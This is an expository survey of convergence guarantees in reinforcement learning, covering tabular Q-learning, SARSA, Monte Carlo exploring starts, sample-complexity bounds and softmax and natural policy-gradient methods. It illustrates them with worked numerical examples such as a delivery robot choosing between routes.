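# Convergence guarantees and undetected failures in deep reinforcement learning policies

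## What does reinforcement learning compute, and what does it mean for it to converge?

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for tasks in which a program makes a series of decisions, each of which affects the situation it faces next. The program, or agent, tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total reward. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) lists competitive games, robotics, autonomous driving, power systems, healthcare and the fine-tuning of large language models among the uses of reinforcement learning. Training produces a policy, a rule that gives an action (or a probability for each action) in every situation the agent may meet. Training converges when the adjustments to the policy settle down, but the word "convergence" is used for settling at several quite different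 outcomes.

### The task and its best solution

The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has five parts:

- a set of states s, which describe the situation (the position of a vehicle, the condition of a patient);
- a set of actions a;
- transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′;
- a reward r(s, a) for each action in each state;
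- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

"Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. The model also assumes that the agent observes the whole state. Murphy (2024) explains in *Reinforcement Learning* that this is a simplification, since in the more general case the agent's observations only partly reveal the state.

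The return of an episode is the discounted sum of its rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead is multiplied by about 0.37. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, no return can exceed 1/(1 − γ), which here is 100. Theorists call this quantity the effective horizon because it measures how far ahead rewards still matter. Tasks that are sure to end don't need discounting, so γ can be set to 1.

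Two functions describe how good a policy π is. The value function V^π(s) is the expected return when the agent starts in state s and follows π. The Q-function Q^π(s, a) is the expected return when the agent starts in s, takes action a even if π would select a different one, and follows π afterwards. Both average over all possible outcomes, weighted by probability, so a state has a single value even if its outcomes vary widely. Episodes may start in different states, with probabilities given by the initial-state distribution ρ. Averaging V^π(s) over ρ yields one number for the whole policy. The visitation distribution describes how often the agent visits each state, or each state-action pair, when it follows the policy from those starting states.

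In an MDP with finitely many states and actions and γ below 1, at least one policy achieves the highest possible value from every state at once. V* and Q* are the value function and Q-function of such an optimal policy. They satisfy the Bellman optimality equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) maxₐ′ Q*(s′, a′)

In this equation, the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, averaged over the possible next states. The equation has exactly one solution, Q*, when γ is below 1. Taking the action with the highest Q* in each state is an optimal policy. A policy that always takes the action with the highest Q-value is called greedy, whether the Q-values are exact or estimated.

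### A delivery robot

A small example will serve throughout. A robot at a depot must deliver a parcel and can take one of two routes. The long route is worth 9. The short route is worth 10, but with probability 1/10,000 it also causes a crash, and a crash costs 100,000. The trip is over after this one choice, so there is no next decision to add and no discounting to do. The Bellman equation reduces to the expected reward of each route:

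Q*(depot, long) = 9

Q*(depot, short) = 10 − (1/10,000) × 100,000 = 10 − 10 = 0

The greedy policy takes the long route, and V*(depot) = 9. The arithmetic is trivial because the probability of a crash and the penalty for it are both known. A robot that must estimate them from its own trips has a much harder problem, which a later section covers.

### Learning from samples

When the transition probabilities and rewards are known, finding the optimal policy is a planning problem. Value iteration, one planning method, starts from any guess at Q*, substitutes it into the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, and repeats with the result as the new guess. Reinforcement learning applies when the probabilities are unknown and the agent has only samples, each consisting of a state, the action taken, the reward received and the next state. As Rawat (2026) explains in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning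 For Economics*, planning methods like value iteration update all states and actions in each sweep and average over all possible next states, while a learning method updates the current state and action from the one next state that occurred.

A tabular method stores a separate estimate for every state or every state-action pair. The robot's table has two entries, and a computer can easily handle tables with tens of thousands. A table is impractical when the state is a camera image, because there are too many possible images and almost none recurs. Function approximation replaces the table with a formula with parameters θ that all states share, such as the weights of a neural network. Experience in one state then changes the estimates for others. This is deliberate, because it lets the agent cope with states it has never seen, but correcting the estimate for one state can also make the estimates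 for others less accurate.

Value-based methods estimate Q* and then act greedily. The classic one is Q-learning. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and arriving in s′, the agent makes the update

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

where the step size α sets how far to move. Suppose the current estimate is 4, the reward is 1, γ is 0.9 and the best estimate in the next state is 10. The target is then 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, and with α = 0.1 the estimate rises from 4 to 4.6. The target itself contains an estimate, so the method corrects one guess towards another. The name for this is bootstrapping. To keep gathering information about other actions, the agent usually behaves ε-greedily, which means that it takes a random action with a small probability ε and the greedy action otherwise.

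A deep Q-network, or DQN, does the same with a neural network in place of the table. Google DeepMind made the approach famous in 2015 with an agent that played 49 Atari games at about the level of a professional games tester. As Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, sets it out, the training adjusts the weights θ to reduce the average of

[ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′; θ⁻) − Q(s, a; θ) ]²

over transitions from a replay buffer. The buffer is a store of past experience from which the algorithm draws at random, so that it does not train on long runs of nearly identical moments. The weights θ⁻ belong to a target network, a copy that trails behind the main network. Without it, every change to the weights would also move the target they are chasing.

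Policy-gradient methods leave out the detour through Q*. They give the policy itself parameters, π(a | s; θ), and change these in whatever direction raises the expected return J(θ). The policy gradient theorem supplies the direction:

∇J(θ) = E [ ∇ log π(a | s; θ) · Q^π(s, a) ]

The average runs over the states that the current policy visits (with later visits discounted) and the actions it takes there. The first factor is the change in θ that makes action a more probable, and the second, Q^π, weights that change by the expected return after taking the action. Q^π is unknown, so the algorithm has to estimate it. REINFORCE, the oldest version, uses the return that followed the action. Actor-critic methods train a second function, the critic, to estimate Q^π. Many versions also subtract V^π(s), which leaves the average direction unchanged but makes the estimates less noisy. The difference is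 the action's advantage, the amount by which its expected return exceeds the policy's average in that state.

### Four questions for any convergence claim

Training may converge to Q* or to an optimal policy, and one does not automatically give the other. In *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs*, Chang and Bansal (2026) study an agent that maximises the probability of ever reaching a target, with no discounting. They first prove that the estimates converge to the true probabilities, and then need a separate argument for the policies. For example, a state might have two actions: "go", which leads to the target, and "wait", which changes nothing. Without a discount, waiting does not reduce the chance of success, since the agent can always go later, so both actions have a Q* of exactly 1. A greedy policy based on these correct values could therefore choose to wait every time and never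 reach the target. Chang and Bansal rule this out by assuming that the agent cannot stay forever in states where the episode is still running. In the ordinary discounted setting, the tie disappears because waiting shrinks the later reward, and the convergence of Q-learning does make the greedy policy optimal in the limit (*Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, 2026).

A policy can also become optimal before its value estimates converge. If every estimate is off by less than half the gap between the values of the best and second-best actions, the greedy choice is already correct. A convergence result may also hold for one policy and not another. Chang and Bansal stress that theirs holds for the greedy policy but not for the ε-greedy behaviour that gathered the data, which never stops taking random actions if ε is fixed.

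Other theorems guarantee less. For policy-gradient methods, they usually guarantee convergence only to a stationary point, a setting of θ where the gradient is zero and no small change brings a first-order gain. Such a point can be a local maximum or part of a plateau below one. With function approximation, the guarantee may be only that the algorithm reaches a bounded region around the right answer. For example, *Finite-Time Convergence of Single-Trajectory Chi-Square Robust Q-Learning With Linear Function Approximation* (2025) gives an error bound with a statistical term, a term for what the chosen functions cannot represent, and a "floor" term. The last two remain in the bound when the functions and settings are fixed. People also say that training has converged when the learning curve goes flat, but this is weaker than any of these guarantees. Rawat warns that the algorithms can settle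 on suboptimal policies without any diagnostic sign.

In the classical results, the estimates converge "almost surely", meaning with probability 1, as the number of samples goes to infinity. Ding states the Q-learning theorem in this form, under conditions covered in the next section. Such a limit does not specify how many samples are needed to reach a given accuracy. The alternative is a finite-sample guarantee, often called PAC, for "probably approximately correct", under which the error after n samples is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Here ε is the acceptable error and δ is the acceptable probability of exceeding it. Chen and colleagues argue that the older limit theorems offer little guidance on how much data a large problem needs, because they hold the size of the problem fixed while the data grow to infinity.

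Chang and Bansal tested two versions of their algorithm, both proven to converge almost surely, and found that they learned at very different speeds. Both make the same kind of update, but one updates during each episode, while the other waits until the episode ends and works backwards. On a benchmark with 623 states, where the goal is 76 steps from the start, the first version's estimate for the starting state still had an error of 1.0 after 280 million samples. The true value was 1, so the first version had learned nothing about that state, although every episode had reached the goal. The backward version had the exact answer within 215 samples. In the first version, information about the goal moves back by only one state per episode, and each estimate averages it with all the earlier, uninformative targets.

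Chang and Bansal note that, for objectives such as reaching a target, the available finite-sample (PAC) guarantees depend on quantities the learner cannot observe, such as the smallest transition probability in the MDP. Without knowing that probability, one cannot calculate how many samples suffice.

The third question is how the theorem measures error. A worst-state measure takes the largest error over all states, or all state-action pairs. An average measure weights each state by how often episodes begin there, or by how often some policy visits it. If a policy is optimal everywhere except in one starting state, where it loses 1,000, and one episode in a million begins in that state, the average loss is 0.001 while the worst-state loss is 1,000. A policy is ε-optimal if its expected return is at most ε below the best possible, so a claim of ε-optimality needs to specify whether it holds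 on average over a given distribution of starting states or from every state. The DQN training loss is also an average, taken over the contents of the replay buffer, so a low loss is no evidence about states that are missing from the buffer. Even a worst-state bound does not exclude a terrible outcome in a particular episode, because the quantity it bounds in each state is still an expected return.

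Finally, a convergence claim holds for a particular MDP and particular starting states. A theorem about learning applies to the process that generated the samples, so if that process was a simulator, the optimal policy is optimal in the simulator. Chen and colleagues distinguish three ways of getting data: the learner can query any state and action, must collect experience by acting, or has only a fixed log of someone else's decisions. The starting states limit what the learner can see in the second case, and the log limits it in the third. Chang and Bansal state their guarantee for a single initial state and discard every state the agent cannot reach from it. This does not weaken their theorem, because the discarded states do not affect the value at that initial state, but the guarantee may not hold if the agent is later started somewhere else.

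## What is guaranteed when every state and action has its own entry in a table?

A table is the easiest case for convergence theory because changing one entry doesn't affect the others. Most theorems for tables depend on one property of the Bellman equation. This property is easiest to see in value iteration because it has no sampling noise.

### Why value iteration converges

Let T(Q) be the table that one sweep of value iteration produces from a table Q, by substituting Q into the right-hand side of the Bellman optimality equation. The optimal table Q* is the one that T leaves unchanged. Suppose the current guess Q is wrong by at most D in every entry. One sweep then acts on the error as follows:

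1. In each next state s′, the largest entry of Q differs from the largest entry of Q* by at most D, because moving every number in a list by at most D cannot move the maximum by more than D.
2. Averaging over the possible next states keeps the difference at D or less.
3. Multiplying by γ brings it down to γD or less.
4. The reward r(s, a) is the same for both tables, so adding it creates no new error.

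Every entry of the new table is therefore within γD of Q*, and after k sweeps every entry is within γᵏD. Mathematicians call an operation with this property a contraction. For example, if a task has one state and one action, which gives a reward of 1 and leads back to the same state, then Q* is 10 when γ = 0.9. Starting from 0, the first three sweeps give 1, 1.9 and 2.71, so the error falls from 10 to 9, 8.1 and 7.29. The same argument shows that the Bellman equation has only one solution. If it had two, T would have to bring them closer together while leaving both unchanged, which is impossible.

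Chen and colleagues use this to show that reaching an error of ε takes at most ln(D/ε)/(1 − γ) sweeps. With γ = 0.99, an initial error D of 100 and a target ε of 0.1, that is 691 sweeps. The number of states does not appear in the formula, although each sweep takes longer when there are more of them. The same bound holds for policy iteration, which computes the exact Q-function of the current policy, switches to the policy that is greedy for it, and repeats. A later section covers how good the greedy policy is when the sweeps stop early.

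The bound applies to the largest error in any state, so it covers the rarest state as well as the most common one. It holds because every sweep updates every entry using the true transition probabilities. A learning agent can't update every entry in each sweep and doesn't have the true probabilities to use.

### Q-learning: the same operation with noise

Q-learning sees only the one next state that occurred, so its target equals the corresponding entry of T(Q) only on average. Each update is a step towards T(Q) plus some noise with mean zero. Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the noise does not prevent convergence. Let α₁, α₂, α₃ and so on be the step sizes that the agent uses on its first, second and third try of a particular state-action pair. If the rewards are bounded, the step sizes lie between 0 and 1, and for every pair

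Σ αᵢ = ∞ and Σ αᵢ² < ∞,

then every entry of the table converges to Q* with probability 1. Step sizes of 1/(i + 1) meet both conditions.

Their proof uses an imaginary card game, which also makes the conditions easier to understand. Each card records the state, action, reward and next state of one experience, and the newest card is on top of the deck. The bottom card holds the initial table. To take action a in state s, the player goes down from the top to the first card that matches s and a, then tosses a coin whose probability of heads is that card's step size. On heads, the player collects the card's reward, moves to its next state and continues with only the cards below. On tails, the player looks for the next match. If the player reaches the bottom card, they receive the initial estimate and the game ends. Watkins and Dayan showed that the Q-learning table after n experiences is exactly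 the optimal Q-function of this game with n cards. They then showed that, as the deck grows, the game's rewards and transition probabilities approach those of the real task.

The first condition ensures that the initial guess loses its influence. If the step sizes were 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, which have a finite sum, the weight left on the initial guess would be (3/4)(8/9)(15/16)…, which tends to 1/2, so half of the guess would stay in the estimate forever. The second condition ensures that the noise averages out. With a constant step size of 0.1, the newest outcome always carries a tenth of the weight and the newest 22 carry about nine tenths, so the estimate keeps moving with the latest outcomes. *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* (Chen and Maguluri, 2026) quantifies this for a class of noisy iterations that includes Q-learning. With a constant step size α,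 its bound on the mean squared error has one part that shrinks geometrically and another, proportional to α, that remains however long training lasts. If the task has no randomness, there is no noise to average, and a step size of 1 gives value iteration.

Each sum runs only over the times the agent tries that state-action pair. The first sum can be infinite for every pair only if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. Watkins and Dayan concede that this may seem a strong condition, but argue that no method could guarantee an optimal policy under a weaker one. For example, suppose action A always gives a reward of 1, while action B gives 0 or 3 with equal probability, for an average of 1.5. An agent that tries each action once and then acts greedily has a 50% chance of getting 0 from B. If that happens, it picks A forever and collects no more data that could correct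 the mistake. Trying B more times first makes this less likely, but no finite number of tries rules it out.

The theorem also assumes that the values are stored in a table. Watkins had shown in 1989 that Q-learning may not converge correctly when they are stored in other ways.

Tsitsiklis (1994), in *Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation and Q-Learning*, gave a second proof, built directly on the contraction, and noted that Jaakkola, Jordan and Singh were developing proofs from the same connection. The existing theory of noisy iterations did not apply easily because it relied on a smooth measure of error, such as Euclidean distance, but the Bellman operation is guaranteed to shrink only the largest error. Tsitsiklis's proof starts from a time after which all errors are below some bound D. Once the agent has updated every entry often enough for the noise to average out, all errors stay below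 a fixed fraction of D, and the argument repeats with this smaller bound. If the agent stopped updating even one entry, the process would halt for all the entries that depend on it.

This proof holds when the agent chooses its next action based on everything it has seen so far, as real agents do. It also covers rewards that are unbounded but have finite variance, and updates that use out-of-date entries, as happens when several processors share a table.

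### SARSA and exploration that fades

The Q-learning target assumes that the agent will take the best action in the next state, whatever it really does there. Singh et al. call such methods off-policy, because they may update values on the basis of actions other than those executed. SARSA is the on-policy counterpart. It uses the action a′ that the agent did take next:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

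SARSA is named after the five items in its update: s, a, r, s′, a′. It estimates the value of the policy the robot actually follows, including its random actions. Suppose the delivery robot can cross a narrow ramp, where one action earns a reward of 10 and the other sends the robot over the edge for a reward of −1,000. If the robot picks at random 10% of the time, it goes over the edge in 5% of crossings, and the ramp is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 1,000 = −40.5. SARSA learns this value, while Q-learning learns 10, which is the correct value for a robot that always takes the better action.

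For SARSA to reach Q*, the probability of a random action must fall to zero, but the agent must still try every state-action pair infinitely often. Under the same step-size conditions, the standard theorem then guarantees convergence to Q* with probability 1. In one suitable schedule, the agent acts at random with probability 1/n on the nth visit to a state. If there are two actions, it picks the one that looks worse with probability 1/(2n), and these probabilities add up to infinity over all visits. If the agent instead acts at random with probability 1/n², they add up to about 0.8, so it may well never try that action again. The 1/n schedule also works only if the agent keeps returning to every state, which not every task allows.

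The 1/n schedule is slow, though. In a million visits to a state, the action that looks worse gets about seven tries. The schedule still satisfies the theorem, but seven tries give very little information about an action with variable results.

### How many samples Q-learning needs

Step sizes that meet the conditions can also be too slow to be useful in practice. In the same one-state task, now with γ = 0.99 and so Q* = 100, a step size of 1/t means that update t multiplies the error by 1 − 0.01/t. After t updates, the error has shrunk by a factor of only about t^0.01. Halving it takes roughly 2¹⁰⁰ updates, or 10³⁰, even though the task has no randomness. *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2021) lists an earlier bound for this step size, by Even-Dar and Mansour, that contains the same factor, 2 to the power 1/(1 − γ). With the step size 1/(1 + (1 − γ)t), which also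 meets the conditions, the error halves after 100 updates and falls to a hundredth of its initial value after about 10,000.

With well-chosen step sizes, the finite-sample results are much better. The bound is simplest when the learner can query any state and action at will. Let S be the number of states and A the number of actions, and let rewards lie between 0 and 1. Up to constants and logarithms, Q-learning then needs about

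SA / ((1 − γ)⁴ ε²)

samples to bring every entry within ε of Q* with high probability. The factor SA is there because each pair needs its own samples. The ε² is the usual price of averaging: half the error costs four times the data. The dependence on the horizon is the expensive part. With γ = 0.99, the factor 1/(1 − γ)⁴ is 100 million.

Li and colleagues proved this bound for ε below 1, and Chen and colleagues have since extended it to every ε up to the largest possible return. On the hardest tasks, any algorithm needs at least on the order of SA / ((1 − γ)³ ε²) samples. Model-based methods, which estimate the transition probabilities from counts and then plan with them, achieve that limit. With γ = 0.99, Q-learning therefore needs about 100 times as much data as the best methods in the worst case. A better proof could not close this gap, because Li and colleagues constructed a task with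 four states and two actions on which Q-learning needs 1/((1 − γ)⁴ ε²) rounds of updates, with either constant step sizes or the rescaled kind above.

They attribute the extra factor to overestimation. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and the estimate of each is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each estimate is right on average, but the larger of the two is +1 three times out of four, so the maximum averages 0.5. Q-learning puts this maximum into its targets, and bootstrapping passes the excess on to earlier states. With only one action, there is no maximum to take, and the extra factor disappears.

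### One stream of experience

An agent that must collect its experience by acting visits some states far more often than others. The theorems for this case assume that a fixed behaviour policy collects the data, and they use two properties of that policy. The first, μ_min, is the long-run fraction of time that the agent spends on its least visited state-action pair. The second is the mixing time t_mix, which is roughly the number of steps until the agent's position no longer depends much on where it started. (Formally, it is the time after which the distribution over pairs is within 1/4 of the long-run distribution in total variation, whatever the start.) Chen and colleagues give the number of steps that Q-learning needs, again up to constants and logarithms, as

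1 / (μ_min (1 − γ)⁴ ε²) + t_mix / (μ_min (1 − γ))

The first term is the earlier bound with 1/μ_min in place of SA. The frequencies of all SA pairs add up to 1, so the smallest is at most 1/(SA), and 1/μ_min is at least SA. The two are equal only if the agent visits all pairs equally often. The second term accounts for the initial period in which the visit frequencies stabilize. It does not depend on ε, so it matters less as the accuracy requirement gets stricter.

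Consider a task with 100 state-action pairs, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, which is 1% of the largest possible return. If the agent visits all pairs equally, μ_min is 1/100 and the leading term is 10¹⁰ steps. If one pair gets only a millionth of the visits, the leading term is 10¹⁴ steps, which is 10,000 times as much data for the same task size and accuracy. At a million steps per second, 10¹⁰ steps take about three hours and 10¹⁴ take about three years. Frequencies this low arise easily. If an agent picks at random between two actions and reaches a certain state only after 20 correct choices in a row, it succeeds about once in a million attempts.

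The guarantee requires so much data because it covers every entry, including the one the agent visits least often. Most of the table may be accurate long before that entry is. Chen and colleagues report a matching lower bound for the first term, so a better proof would not remove the dependence on μ_min for Q-learning. In *Sample Complexity of Asynchronous Q-Learning*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2020) analysed a variance-reduced version, which lowers the noise in the updates. This reduced the horizon factor to 1/(1 − γ)³ but did not remove the 1/μ_min factor. If the behaviour policy never visits some state-action pair, μ_min is zero and there is no guarantee.

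A large μ_min also does not mean that the agent has often seen every outcome of each action. It measures how often the agent tries each action in each state, so it can be large even when one of an action's outcomes is extremely rare. The robot's short route, discussed in a later section, is an example.

### Monte Carlo learning with exploring starts

Monte Carlo learning with exploring starts addresses the lack of visits by starting each episode with a randomly drawn state and action, where every pair has a positive probability of being drawn. The agent then follows its current greedy policy to the end of the episode, and the return becomes a sample for Q. The initial-visit version updates only the entry for the pair that started the episode, while the first-visit version updates every pair that occurred, using the return from its first occurrence. The usual step size is 1/n, which makes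 each entry the plain average of its returns. The method does not bootstrap and looks simpler than Q-learning, but Sutton and Barto, in their standard textbook, called its convergence one of the most fundamental open theoretical questions in the field.

The difficulty is that the returns come from the current policy, which may be bad, so the target is no longer T(Q). An error of D in the table adds at most γD to the target in Q-learning, but in the Monte Carlo method it can make the agent choose wrongly at every later step of the episode, and the losses add up. Delattre and Fournier (2025), in *Markov Decision Processes*, found that the factor γ then becomes γ/(1 − γ), once overestimates have died away. This is below 1 only if γ is below 1/2, and for such γ they proved that the first-visit method converges to optimal performance. With γ = 0.9 the factor is 9 and the argument fails, although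 they stress that the algorithm might still work. Wang and colleagues, in *On the Convergence of the Monte Carlo Exploring Starts Algorithm* (2020), had proved convergence for tasks in which an optimal policy never visits the same state twice. Others had proved it for the initial-visit version when all pairs are equally likely to start an episode and all entries share the same step sizes.

In *Exploring Starts Are Not Enough*, Oliviers and Vinnicombe (2026) found tasks outside these cases where the method settles on the wrong values. Their first example has three states in a ring and γ = 0.9. In each state the agent can "move", which gives a reward of 1, or "stay", which gives no reward, and after every action the episode ends with probability 0.1. Always moving is optimal and has a value of 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.9), or about 5.3. One episode in ten starts from a state-action pair drawn uniformly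 at random, and a rule that depends on the current estimates picks most of the other starts. From one particular initial table of estimates, 99.6% of runs of the initial-visit method converged to estimates of about 1.6 for both actions in every state, and the other 0.4% reached the correct values.

This happens because of how the starts and the step sizes interact. For most of the run, the greedy policy cycles through policies with one or two wrong actions, and "move" gets more updates than "stay" in every state, so its step size of 1/n becomes smaller. Occasionally, the greedy policy becomes optimal by chance. All the estimates are then too low and start to rise. But "stay" has larger steps, so it overtakes "move" in some state, and the policy is wrong again. Q-learning would converge with the same starts, because Tsitsiklis's theorem allows the choice of what to try to depend on past experience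 and requires only that every state-action pair keeps getting updates.

Oliviers and Vinnicombe propose a repair that divides the step size by the probability of the starting action, given the starting state. If episodes that begin in some state start with "move" 80% of the time and "stay" 20% of the time, the step sizes become 1.25α and 5α. Multiplied by those frequencies, both equal α, so the way starts are chosen favors neither action. With this change, they proved that the initial-visit version converges to Q* with probability 1, provided that every pair's starting probability stays above a fixed positive number, ties between actions are broken at random, and the step sizes α shrink suitably. Earlier repairs divided by the probability of the whole state-action pair, which requires knowing how likely every state is as a start. That is infeasible in chess, which has around 10⁴⁵ positions,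 but the probabilities of the few dozen legal moves in one position are easy to track.

For the first-visit version, the subject of Sutton and Barto's question, the evidence against convergence is strong but not yet a proof. Oliviers and Vinnicombe built a ring of 13 states and showed that the method settles on a suboptimal point when the noise is averaged out. They then simulated 40,000 runs of a billion steps each with the noise included. Each run began as if the agent had already updated each "stay" entry M times, with M between 3,000 and 12,000. The share of runs that escaped to the optimum was about (2,200/M)^5.4, which is 19% for the smallest M and 0.01% for the largest. The greedy policy was optimal in about 15% of steps, but in the trapped runs it never stayed optimal. They continued a sample of the trapped runs to a trillion steps, and none escaped.

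The rule for choosing starts was designed to produce this result, and a less contrived rule might not produce it. Still, the rule gave every state-action pair a positive probability at every step, which is all that exploring starts require. The proven fix covers only the initial-visit version, which updates one entry per episode and ignores information from the rest of the episode about other states.

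## When do policy-gradient methods reach the best policy?

Q-learning reaches Q* only if the agent keeps trying every action in every state. Policy-gradient methods have a similar requirement, which is visible in the formula for the gradient. The theory is most complete for a tabular softmax policy, which has one parameter θ(s, a) for each state-action pair and converts the parameters into probabilities:

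π(a | s) = exp θ(s, a) / Σ_b exp θ(s, b)

A softmax policy gives every action a positive probability, so it can only approach a policy that always picks the same action, as its parameters grow to infinity. Training raises V^π(μ), the policy's average value over a distribution μ of starting states. The designer may choose a μ that differs from ρ, the distribution of starting states from which the finished policy has to perform. Most of the theorems below assume exact gradients, so they describe training without sampling noise.

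### The three factors of the gradient

For this policy, Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, write the gradient as

∂V^π(μ)/∂θ(s, a) = 1/(1 − γ) · d(s) · π(a | s) · A(s, a)

Here d(s) is the policy's discounted visitation frequency when episodes start from μ, and A(s, a) is the advantage. The sign of the advantage determines whether θ(s, a) goes up or down, while the visitation frequency and the action probability π(a | s) affect only how fast it changes.

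If the delivery robot takes the long route with probability p, its expected return is 9p, the advantage of the long route is 9 − 9p, and the gradient for that route is 9p(1 − p). The gradient is 2.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.089 at both p = 0.99 and p = 0.01. A small gradient can therefore mean either that the policy is nearly optimal or that it almost never selects the better action.

Now suppose that d(s) = 0. The product is then zero for every action in s, whatever the advantages, so the update does not change any of the parameters θ(s, a). This happens because V^π(μ) does not depend on behaviour in a state that no episode reaches. If the policy never visits s during training, its action probabilities there keep their initial values.

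A policy may visit a state even if it never starts there. A softmax policy gives every action a positive probability, so it has some chance of reaching any state that some sequence of actions can reach from μ. *Low Variance Trust Region Optimization with Independent Actors and Sequential Updates* (2026) uses this fact to show that the coverage constant in such theorems is finite once unreachable states are removed.

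But the chance can be far too small to be useful. Agarwal and colleagues analyse a chain of H + 2 states in which only one of four actions leads towards the reward at the far end. The policy's parameters are the action probabilities themselves. If the policy takes the right action with probability below 1/4 in every state, then in long chains the gradient is at most (1/3)^(H/4). With H = 600 that is below 10⁻⁷¹, even though the policy's return is at least 75 below the optimum. Single-precision arithmetic would round this gradient to zero. Algorithms that deliberately seek out unfamiliar states can learn the same task with a number of samples that grows only polynomially with the length of the chain.

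Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, give an example in which training never visits one of the states. Every action leads back to the same state, so the MDP is a set of separate one-state tasks. If μ leaves out one state, training can converge to a policy that is optimal in all the others but wrong in that one. The policy's average value over μ is still as high as possible, so the training objective does not reflect the mistake.

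### Why gradient ascent can find the global optimum

The average value is not a concave function of the parameters, so in principle gradient ascent could stop at a local maximum. Agarwal and colleagues rule this out with an identity for the gap between the optimal policy π* and the current policy π:

V*(ρ) − V^π(ρ) = 1/(1 − γ) · Σₛ d*(s) Σₐ π*(a | s) A^π(s, a)

Here d*(s) is how often π* visits s, starting from ρ. If π is not optimal, the right-hand side is positive, so some action has a positive advantage in some state that π* visits. If π also visits that state and gives the action a positive probability, all three factors of the gradient are positive. A suboptimal policy with full coverage therefore cannot have a zero gradient.

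This does not prove convergence, because the probability of the better action could shrink towards zero during training, and the gradient would then shrink too. Agarwal and colleagues showed that this does not happen if μ(s) is positive for every state and the step size is at most (1 − γ)³/8. The value of every state then rises to its optimum as the number of updates goes to infinity. With γ = 0.99, the largest step size the theorem covers is about 0.0000001.

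Mei and colleagues added a convergence rate under the same assumption about starts. After t updates, the gap to the optimum is at most a constant divided by t. They also proved that plain softmax policy gradient cannot converge faster than 1/t, apart from the constant. The constant can be very large because it contains 1/c², where c is the lowest probability that the policy gives to the best action in any state at any time during training. The proof shows that c is positive but not how small it can be.

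They illustrate the problem with a single choice between three actions worth 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. Starting from probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, the policy is close to optimal after 100 updates. With the first two probabilities swapped, getting that close takes more than 7,000. In the swapped case, both good actions at first have nearly the same advantage over the average, but the second-best action has five times the probability, so its parameter grows faster and the policy soon chooses it almost every time. The best action is then only 0.1 better than the average and has a tiny probability, both of which make its gradient small.

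### The distribution mismatch coefficient

The bounds also depend on how well the training starts cover the states that an optimal policy visits. The distribution mismatch coefficient measures this:

D = maxₛ d*(s) / μ(s)

Suppose that an important state has a start probability of 1/1,000 in training, but the optimal policy spends 20% of its discounted time there. The ratio for that state is 0.2/0.001 = 200, and D is 200 if no other state has a larger ratio. Agarwal and colleagues' bound for projected gradient ascent, which adjusts the action probabilities directly, is proportional to

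S A D² / ((1 − γ)⁶ ε²)

updates, where S and A are the numbers of states and actions. D² is 40,000 in the example. If training started in that state 20% of the time, its ratio would be 1. Xiao (2022), in *On the Convergence Rates of Policy Gradient Methods*, improved the other factors to 1/((1 − γ)⁵ ε), but D² remains. Mei and colleagues' bound contains a similar squared ratio and, on top of it, the inverse of the smallest start probability, which here is at least 1,000. These are upper bounds, so training need not take 40,000 times as long, but the theorems do not promise anything faster.

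D is at most S if training starts are uniform. If μ gives zero probability to a state that the optimal policy visits, D is infinite and the bounds guarantee nothing. The ideal μ would match how often the optimal policy visits each state, which nobody knows before training.

A small D also does not mean that the policy would recover if something put it in a state that a good policy avoids. If the optimal policy never visits a state, that state has d*(s) = 0 and adds nothing to D, however rarely training starts there. D indicates only how hard it is to do well from ρ. A later section covers starts in avoided states.

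### Exponential time despite good coverage

Good coverage does not guarantee fast learning. In *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2021), the training conditions are close to ideal: episodes start in every state with equal probability, the initial policy picks every action with equal probability, and the gradients are exact. No state has more than three actions. D is at most S. Yet for any γ above 0.96 and a large enough number of states, there is an MDP on which softmax policy gradient with step size η needs at least

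(c₁/η) · S^(2^(c₂/(1 − γ)))

updates to bring the average gap below 0.07, where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) appears in an exponent of an exponent.

The MDP contains a chain of key states, about as many as the effective horizon, each linked to many auxiliary states. The first two key states need at least S/η updates. For each later one, the number of updates is roughly that of the key state two places earlier, raised to the power 1.5. If one key state took 1,000 updates, the key state two places later would take about 32,000, and the next two at the same spacing would take 5.6 million and 13 billion. The best action in a later state can look bad while the policy is still poor in the states that follow it, so the action's probability falls. Because the gradient is proportional to this probability, raising it again takes a very long time. In Mei and colleagues'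 bound, this corresponds to an extremely small c.

Li and colleagues designed this example as a worst case, and ordinary tasks may be much easier. But it rules out any general guarantee that softmax policy gradient will find a good policy in a reasonable time, even when it is certain to converge in the limit.

### Natural policy gradient and regularisation

Natural policy gradient removes the two factors that slow learning down. It multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly each parameter affects the action probabilities in the states that the policy visits. For a tabular softmax policy, d(s) and π(a | s) cancel, and the update becomes

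θ(s, a) ← θ(s, a) + η A(s, a) / (1 − γ)

Suppose the robot takes the long route 1% of the time. With a step size of 1, an ordinary gradient update raises this to 1.2%, and a natural gradient update raises it to 98.8%. Agarwal and colleagues proved that natural policy gradient needs at most 2/((1 − γ)² ε) updates to come within ε of the optimum, regardless of D or the number of states or actions. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the bound is 20,000 updates.

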